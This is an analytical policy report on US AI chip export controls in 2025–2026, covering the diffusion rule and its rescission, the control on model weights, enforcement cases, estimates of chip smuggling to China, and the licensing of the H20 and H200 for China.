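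### Approved operators and their duties

BIS offered two kinds of approval. Operators based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for a universal one, which covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the partners, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates, and up to 250,000 across all the middle-group countries.

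Operators from the middle group could apply for national approval, one country at a time. BIS set their limits to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Approval came with security conditions. According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), operators would have to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard the US government applies to cloud services for its unclassified data. BIS would also set requirements on ownership, staff and suppliers.

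The national caps were therefore less restrictive than they appeared. By 2027 a single approved operator could have held more than six times its host country's basic cap, and several could have operated in the same country. BIS said it intended the caps to encourage operators to seek approval. A country would have struggled to build large data centres only if its operators could not or would not accept American security conditions.

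### The control on model weights

The rule also created an export control on the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's help. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporting these weights required a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the United States and its 18 partners. Under a new foreign direct product rule, the control also applied to models that companies trained abroad on controlled chips.

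BIS gave two reasons for being stricter with weights than with chips. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so a single leak could be permanent. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with things like biological weapons.

Despite the presumption of denial, American developers could store their own models without a licence in any country outside the embargoed group, if the site met specified security requirements. BIS gave them until January 2026 to comply. Customers abroad could keep using the models over the internet, because the rule placed no new limits on access through apps or programming interfaces.

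The control on model weights was the only part of the chip controls that would have regulated what frontier AI developers did with their own models, and it applied only to exports. A developer could still train any model in the United States and release it to the public there without safety testing. It could also avoid the control by publishing the weights. BIS knew of no open model trained above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. As open models improved, fewer closed models would have needed a licence.

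These exemptions make much more sense if the aim was to prevent theft by a rival than if it was to prevent harm from the model itself. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also argued that slowing the spread of each generation of models would leave time for "the development of safety mitigations" before the weights circulated worldwide.

### Arguments for and against the rule

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries", according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The 2023 rule already required a licence for those sales, but it did little when the seller did not know that a Chinese company owned the buyer. With a worldwide licence requirement,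 BIS could examine large orders before they shipped.

The other main worry was training abroad. American developers wanted to build large clusters overseas, and BIS accepted that some would have to. Without conditions, the most capable models might end up in data centres whose owners, staff or suppliers had ties to China. The rule made access to chips conditional on better security, which no American law directly required of these companies.

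Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. It argued that the government would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. This threat was probably weak in the short run, since the controls on tools and memory left Chinese firms with few AI chips to spare. It was more serious over a decade, because a government that plans power stations and data centres around a supplier wants to know that it can deliver.

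Allies objected to the ranking itself. The list of partners included ten European Union members but not the other 17, so the rule divided the EU's single market. The European Commission expressed concern on the day of the announcement. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, reported considerable pushback from allies and domestic AI companies.

One of the Trump administration's complaints was that the rule was too complex. That was fair, given its new licence exceptions, two types of approval and ceilings that rose every quarter. But much of the complexity came from exceptions meant to spare ordinary buyers from needing a licence. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 800 extra submissions, half the number of licence applications a year it had forecast for the 2022 chip controls.

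### May 2025: in force but not enforced

In late January 2025, lawyers at Gibson Dunn expected the new administration to keep the rule's underlying aims. The firm's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start preparing for the rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

On 13 May BIS announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the AI diffusion rule. The agency called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to formally rescind and replace it. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, at the start of a Gulf tour that produced several large AI deals.

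BIS said that it would rescind only portions of the diffusion rule and issue a more streamlined framework, but the replacement never appeared. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule entitled "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation. Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that the administration had drafted two replacements and issued neither.

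A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress. A 1996 law requires agencies to submit every new rule to Congress, which can then overturn it through a fast-track procedure.

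Commerce replied that it had only begun the process of rescission and was using its ordinary discretion over whom to pursue. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, rejected the argument about discretion. It held that an agency can set priorities among cases, but Commerce had suspended every duty in the rule for everybody, with no end date. Commerce had also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact" on the market, which suggested that it was more than an internal matter. GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce had to send it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO agreed with Commerce that the diffusion rule was still law.

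GAO cannot force an agency to act on such a decision. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to judge the risk for themselves. An exporter that followed the press release was ignoring a regulation in force, and had only the agency's assurance that it would not be punished.

### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

The most serious dispute was over the requirement for a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, which dated from 2023, before the diffusion rule. In January 2025 BIS simplified its regulations by moving this requirement, for upper-tier chips, into the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later it stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, but did not say whether it had also stopped enforcing the older one.

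An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", argued that a company that built Nvidia's best chips into servers could legally sell them to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese technology firm. The memo circulated quickly in Washington, and BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that such sales needed a licence and always had. BIS reasoned that because this requirement predated the diffusion rule, its promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales to companies without a parent company from China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement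 of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

Hawkins reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that some officials and export control specialists had privately said no licence requirement was in effect before that Sunday. But a BIS official said there had never been a gap and that anyone who had shipped without a licence had broken the law. The memo also claimed, without offering evidence, that BIS had confirmed the gap to a company in writing that spring. The official called this false, but when Hawkins asked about other written communications, he was told that BIS was reviewing its records.

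BIS had the better argument on the text of the regulations. GAO had found 19 days earlier that the diffusion rule was still law, and the rule plainly required a licence for these sales. Punishing a seller would have been harder, because BIS had publicly told companies that it was not enforcing the provision that now contained this requirement, and it did not mention an exception until a year later. A defendant could reasonably have argued that it had not received fair warning.

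Nobody has established how many chips went through the loophole. One industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely been buying "at scale". Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place, and reported that some firms had continued to apply for licences to supply Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia said its partners had always behaved as if there were no loophole. Nvidia itself could not have used one, because BIS had imposed a separate licence requirement on it by letter. The anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but the uncertainty is itself a drawback of how BIS dropped the rule.

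A second possible gap concerned chip factories. The January 2025 foundry rule presumes that advanced processors belong in the upper tier, so it has little effect if upper-tier chips need no licence for the country in question. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, said BIS had arguably nullified the foundry rule without repealing it. BIS denied this too, and its May guidance did not directly address the point.

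### November 2026: what BIS removed and what it kept

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule as part of the remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS deleted most of the diffusion rule, including several licence exceptions and the entry for model weights. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) described the rescission as formalising the guidance of May 2025.

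Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept two provisions. One is a licence exception for private companies that develop, make or store AI chips outside the embargoed countries, which keeps parts moving through the supply chain. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025, the product rule covered only chips that were going to certain countries or involved certain companies. The diffusion rule replaced the list of countries with the word "worldwide". An advanced chip made in Taiwan now falls under American jurisdiction wherever it is going, although it may not need a licence. BIS can therefore add a licence requirement for another country without first extending its jurisdiction, and the November rule added one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

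### Friends, rivals and a change of president

One reading of this history, supported by the order of events, is that chip controls last only when they restrict rivals rather than friendly countries. The administration stopped requiring licences for Polish and Indian buyers after allies and industry protested, and left that part of the rule unenforced for a year and a half. When it appeared that the same decision might have freed Chinese subsidiaries, BIS issued guidance within two days. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the guidance, while Democratic senators Warren and Andy Kim criticised the administration for allowing the doubt to arise.

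A simpler rival explanation is the change of president. President Trump took office a week after the rule came out, and the compliance date meant that his administration would decide whether to enforce it. No company had yet complied with most of the rule, so few stood to lose from its repeal. Trump had also revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. If the Democrats had won the 2024 election, the caps might well have taken effect, perhaps with Poland and a few other countries moved up to the first group.

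The change of president probably explains why the diffusion rule was dropped in May 2025, but not why parts of it were kept. The new administration kept Biden's licence requirements for China, claimed never to have stopped enforcing the one for Chinese subsidiaries, and preserved the rule's worldwide jurisdiction. It would have had no reason to be so selective if it only wanted to undo its predecessor's work. Gibson Dunn's lawyers correctly predicted that concern about China would outlast the election, but they also expected the caps to survive because of it, and the caps did not.

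Even so, the administration was willing to bind some friendly countries. The 2023 rule required licences for the Gulf states, and the November 2026 rule did the same for Singapore and Brazil. In both cases BIS was worried about diversion from particular countries, and in November it exempted sales to American-owned buyers there. The diffusion rule, by contrast, covered countries that were not under suspicion and limited how much American cloud companies could build abroad. It also fixed terms in advance that the new administration may have preferred to negotiate. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the administration might use new chip restrictions as leverage in trade talks with individual countries.

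The episode is weaker evidence on whether a control on model weights could survive. The objections on record were mainly about chips and markets, and BIS rescinded the weights control with the rest of the rule before any developer had met its security measures. But BIS had 18 months to decide which parts of the diffusion rule to keep, and it did not keep the weights control. With entry 4E091 gone, an American developer can again store a frontier model in most countries without meeting the security conditions that the entry would have imposed.

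## What makes a rule binding, and how far the chip controls are

For 22 months the export regulations contained a control on model weights, but BIS never enforced it, so in practice it bound nobody.

To be binding, a rule must impose a legal duty, make clear who owes it (the addressee), set a penalty for breaching it, and be enforced in a way that changes what the addressee does. A lawyer can usually check the first three requirements by reading the text. The fourth is harder to check because it means comparing what companies do with what they would have done without the rule.

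Governments also influence AI companies in ways that fail at least one of these tests or demand very little. A voluntary commitment imposes no legal duty, so under the executive order of June 2026, a developer can decline to show the government a new model before release without breaking the law. A disclosure duty is law and may carry fines, but a company can often satisfy it by describing what it already does. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but mostly lets them decide what to include. Government pressure can work faster than either, but it ends when the official loses interest or the company defies the threat and the official doesn't act on it. Gina Raimondo's 2023 warning about redesigned chips, for example, did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20.

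### The Export Control Reform Act

Congress decided very little about chips when it passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code, the president "shall control" exports, re-exports and transfers of goods under American jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. Most of the work falls to the commerce secretary, whose tasks include keeping lists of controlled goods and dangerous foreign buyers, requiring licences, attaching conditions to them, making exceptions, notifying individual companies that they need a licence, and taking any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. BIS therefore set every threshold in the chip rules, including those for total processing performance, without a vote in Congress.

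On paper, the act limits export controls. The U.S. Code's *§ 4811. Statement of policy* allows them only after the government has fully considered their effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy. But a company that thinks BIS has ignored these limits will struggle to get a court to consider the argument.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules and how people can challenge them. Under the exemption, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, BIS does not have to take public comment on a chip rule, and a company cannot ask a judge to strike the rule down as arbitrary, which is the standard way to attack a federal regulation. The company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded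 its powers, but such cases are hard to win. Anyone facing a civil penalty is entitled to a hearing, and the president must notify two congressional committees before the regulations change.

The exemption is older than the 2018 act. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, called the same exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary and recommended repeal, though it accepted that courts would need to avoid burdening foreign policy. Congress kept the exemption. As a result, companies cannot use ordinary litigation to hold up a chip rule for years, and nobody can use it to make BIS enforce a rule it has decided to ignore.

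Under the act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties do not require proof of intent. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets the maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which makes it illegal for other businesses to take part in an export with that company. It can issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days without hearing the company first.

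Even the maximum fine may not deter a seller who expects not to be caught. Suppose a company earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales, and the fine is twice the value of the sales. On average, the company still profits if its chance of having to pay is below 25 per cent (0.5 divided by 2). A denial order is a much greater threat to a large manufacturer, which could lose most of its foreign customers.

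The duty extends beyond the exporter. Nobody may buy, sell, finance, transport or service a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS's regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of a violation. Investigators can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoided the facts. Many disputes about smuggling concern this definition because a chip may pass through several companies before it reaches China.

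### Settlements and prosecutions

In April 2023 Seagate, an American hard drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million, the largest penalty BIS has imposed on its own. Seagate had sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without a licence after the foreign direct product rule of 2020 took effect. Its only two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, which is evidence that the rule changed conduct, although Seagate apparently thought it could carry on.

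Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million and plead guilty to a criminal charge. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes Cadence's Chinese customers as critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons.

The Applied Materials case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon. The buyer was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2020. Applied then sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and from there to China, without a licence. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 such shipments, worth about $126 million. The $252 million penalty was twice their value, the legal maximum according to BIS (2026). The company also agreed to audits, and the managers responsible no longer work there. BIS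 suspended a three-year export ban. James, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission closed a related investigation without action and that Applied did not admit criminal wrongdoing.

Seagate paid about 27 per cent of the value of its illegal sales and Applied paid 200 per cent, which suggests that BIS has become tougher. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the agency, told a House committee that too many businesses had regarded export controls as a cost of doing business (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

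Those totals include criminal penalties, and they depend heavily on when a few large cases close. Civil penalties came to $108 million in 2025, of which Cadence accounted for $95 million. Seagate's settlement in 2023, under the previous administration, was almost three times the entire civil total for 2025. Comparing 2025 with 2024 therefore makes recent enforcement look stronger than comparing it with 2023 would.

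BIS investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, with prison terms totaling about 222 years. Many of the convictions had nothing to do with chips. The BIS list includes people who sent guns to Mexico and one who falsified export papers for a ring that smuggled stolen vehicles.

The largest chip prosecution began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over servers that the American company Super Micro builds around Nvidia's chips. One defendant, Wally Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A smaller case, against a company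 called Hao Global, led to a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s.

None of the big corporate settlements, including Bosch's, was about AI chips. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, found that almost every case in the enforcement surge of early 2026 involved sales to SMIC. This may be partly because cases take years to settle. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. At that pace, a case about AI chips sold in 2024 might not close until 2028 or later.

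### Enforcement staff and budget

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million in the 2026 fiscal year, less than a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. BIS (2025) told Congress that its enforcement officers handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, far more than officers at comparable agencies.

Only 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, and officers at American embassies and consulates did most of them. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, and all but 54 took place after the goods had shipped.

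The bureau has grown, but mostly for other reasons. GAO found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that it used most of the recent money to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for technology supply chains. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. The administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau for 2027, up from $235 million, according to Torres (2026), a trade lawyer.

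Kessler asked for 669 enforcement positions and 65 officials overseas. His request would double the unit, but he said it should be "orders of magnitude larger". The caseload figures make his complaint believable, even though agency heads usually want bigger budgets.

### How many chips reached China

Researchers infer the number of smuggled chips from indictments, press investigations and sellers' advertisements, because nobody has counted them. They usually give the number in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total calculation speed.

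Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced an early estimate of chip smuggling to China for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the likely sales of each. Both figures were very uncertain, and one vendor could plausibly sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) therefore gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS (2025) calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

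Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For chips leaving legitimate supply chains, it added up publicly alleged cases, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For chips on sale inside China, it adapted the CNAS method and got 700,000. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on alleged cases.

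| Estimate | Period | Method | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Vendors multiplied by sales per vendor | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | CNAS estimate projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | Blend of alleged cases and market estimate | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

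The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since the two later ones both borrow from CNAS. Epoch's list of cases is long, but two of them, Super Micro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on it, and no court has established how many chips went to China in either case. The estimates depend most on the guess about how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch thought that anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of it might have been detected.

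Trade statistics separately suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have little reason to hide from Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. At the prices and mix of chips in the Super Micro case, the gap would represent roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also found signs that universities and research institutes were acquiring restricted Nvidia chips directly, based on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data.

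Smugglers have very likely moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1.5 million is still mostly guesswork.

### Megaspeed and the hearings of December 2026

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a cloud company and bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 or so are unexplained. They could have gone to China, or been in storage, in transit or at sites the inspectors did not visit.

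Megaspeed's ownership is also in question. About three weeks after the October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies abroad, ownership moved from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a new Singaporean firm. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, describes these events in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing on the New York Times. He adds that Megaspeed ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash but bought billions of dollars of chips after winning Alibaba as a customer.

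The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of what is known comes from unnamed officials. As of 1 December 2026, no charges were public.

A rule is binding when the law requires compliance and a government can punish violations. The US chip controls meet this test. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and willful violations can bring criminal fines and up to 20 years in prison. The controls also cover some chips made abroad with US technology. However, they mainly govern who can obtain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and they set no general safety standards for the AI systems developers build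 with them.

House members questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman who led the questioning accused him of "willful blindness". The next day, House members interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said afterward that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export controls, but Teter had said he wasn't really in charge of them, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). This is a politician's account of a private interview, though the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, came away with similar concerns.

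Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had not acknowledged before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also confirmed that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to look inside some of the boxes.

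Huang denied the more serious allegations. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement that he had repeatedly lied to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied that his earlier statements were not lies, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would send them to China.

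The hearing did not establish how many chips Megaspeed received, whether it sent any to China, or what Nvidia knew. McGuire found Huang's answers on the numbers evasive, and thought the hearings pointed to a "massive compliance failure" whatever investigators conclude about what Nvidia knew. Other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped. Huang argued that Nvidia could not answer for its customers' sales.

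Documents may be better than testimony for settling what Nvidia knew. Gioino (2026) reports in *Troubling and potentially telling* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what warnings the company received. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

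### Whether a leaky rule can bind

On one reading, the controls do not really bind. If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The agency responsible has a few hundred enforcement staff to cover every controlled product in the world, and no large company has yet paid a major penalty over AI chips. A determined buyer with money and a shell company seems to have had a reasonable chance of getting chips.

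But the chip controls mainly address sellers, not buyers. They can bind sellers even if some buyers get round them, just as tax law binds employers and shopkeepers even though some people hide their income. Nvidia redesigned its products several times to comply. Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would have no reason to pay that premium if they could order from the manufacturer. Epoch's median estimate also amounts to only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

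This defence works only if the sellers are mostly obeying. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have accused a board member of an American manufacturer, someone the rule clearly covers. If investigators find that Nvidia deliberately avoided learning about Megaspeed, the largest company bound by the rule will have failed to obey it. Neither allegation has been proven.

A licence requirement also restrains sellers only as far as BIS refuses licences. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to supply companies on the Entity List, mostly SMIC and Huawei, while the agency granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The current administration chose that comparison to make its predecessor look lax, but it shows how much the constraint on sellers can change while the duty to get a licence stays the same.

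So far, the evidence fits the second reading better for direct sales by large companies. Those sellers have a clear duty, an identifiable product and a lot to lose, and most of them changed what they sold and to whom. The controls have been much weaker further down the supply chain, where a sale to a Singaporean or Malaysian company was usually lawful unless the seller knew about a Chinese parent or destination. Since November 2026 many of those sales have needed a licence, and a prosecutor seeking a civil penalty for an unlicensed one doesn't have to prove what the seller knew about where the chips would end up.

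## How the controls were loosened and tightened in 2025 and 2026

A rule that binds companies firmly can still be short-lived, depending on who can change it, how fast, and what they might accept in exchange. In April 2025 Nvidia could no longer lawfully ship an H20 to China without a licence, and by August the government was granting those licences in return for a promised share of the revenue. BIS changed several of its most important chip controls in 2025 and 2026, and some of those changes came out of trade talks with China.

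### The H20 and the 15 per cent

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China, and that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese buyers and had few other customers for it, so it took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and cancelled orders.

Three months later the administration quietly reversed its decision and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. BIS did not publish a rule either time. The licence requirement stayed in place, and only the government's willingness to approve applications changed.

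Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the reversal to a trade deal under which China would ship rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need for motors and weapons. Officials also argued that selling China a weaker American chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Under the first rationale, the administration could restore the control whenever China withheld magnets, but the second implies that it should never have restricted the H20.

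In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had not published any regulation requiring it.

There was little revenue to share because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain whether the chip contained a "back door", citing proposals in Congress to put location tracking in exported chips. Legislation that had not passed was therefore already affecting sales.

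### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

Under the affiliates rule of 30 September 2025, an exporter had to check whether listed organisations together owned half or more of a customer. If one listed company owned 30 per cent and another owned 25 per cent, the customer came under the same restrictions as its owners. An exporter that did not know who owned its customer had to find out or apply for a licence.

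The rule affected companies well outside AI. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024. Before the rule, Nexperia could buy American goods freely because BIS had not listed it by name.

On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, including a licence requirement for some products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to pause their new measures for a year. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November, 41 days after publishing it.

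The rule was due to return in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), filed four days before the deadline, postponed it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. BIS said it had not considered the public comments on the original rule when it decided on the extension.

China took matching steps on 9 November. It extended by two months its suspension of a ban on exporting dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, as reported in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and its suspension of trade and investment restrictions on 11 others. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) linked the second extension to trade talks in New York and Washington in late September. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing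 room* (2026) similarly interpreted the American extension as giving the truce more time.

The gap in the Entity List was just as wide a year later, so the administration evidently valued the truce more than closing it. American weapons makers also need rare earths, so this was not necessarily a choice of commerce over security. But it gave Beijing a reason to think that it could get a control suspended by restricting something the United States needed. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return on 10 January, and exporters that stop checking their customers' owners may have to start again at short notice.

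### The January 2026 rule on the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, which calculates almost seven times as fast as the H20, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Until then BIS had applied a presumption of denial to chips of this kind.

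BIS put the decision into a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. The regulation moved chips to case-by-case review if they had a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and were already on sale in the United States. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, stayed under the presumption of denial.

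To get case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security required an applicant to meet a long list of conditions:

- **US supply.** Sales to China must not delay any order from an American customer for the company's advanced chips, or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch.
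- **US testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there, although it may test a sample from each batch.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer must screen its own customers, describe its physical security, and keep military users and listed organisations from using the chips remotely.
- **Remote users.** The applicant must list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places.
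- **Trained models.** A cloud provider or its customers may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The volume condition still allows large exports to China. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could have sent 500,000 to China. That is not far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The limit also applies to each product separately, so a second eligible chip would have its own allowance.

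Most of the supply conditions are meant to protect American buyers from shortages, not to keep computing power out of China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would similarly have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. His office said the January rule incorporated the bill's core principles, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

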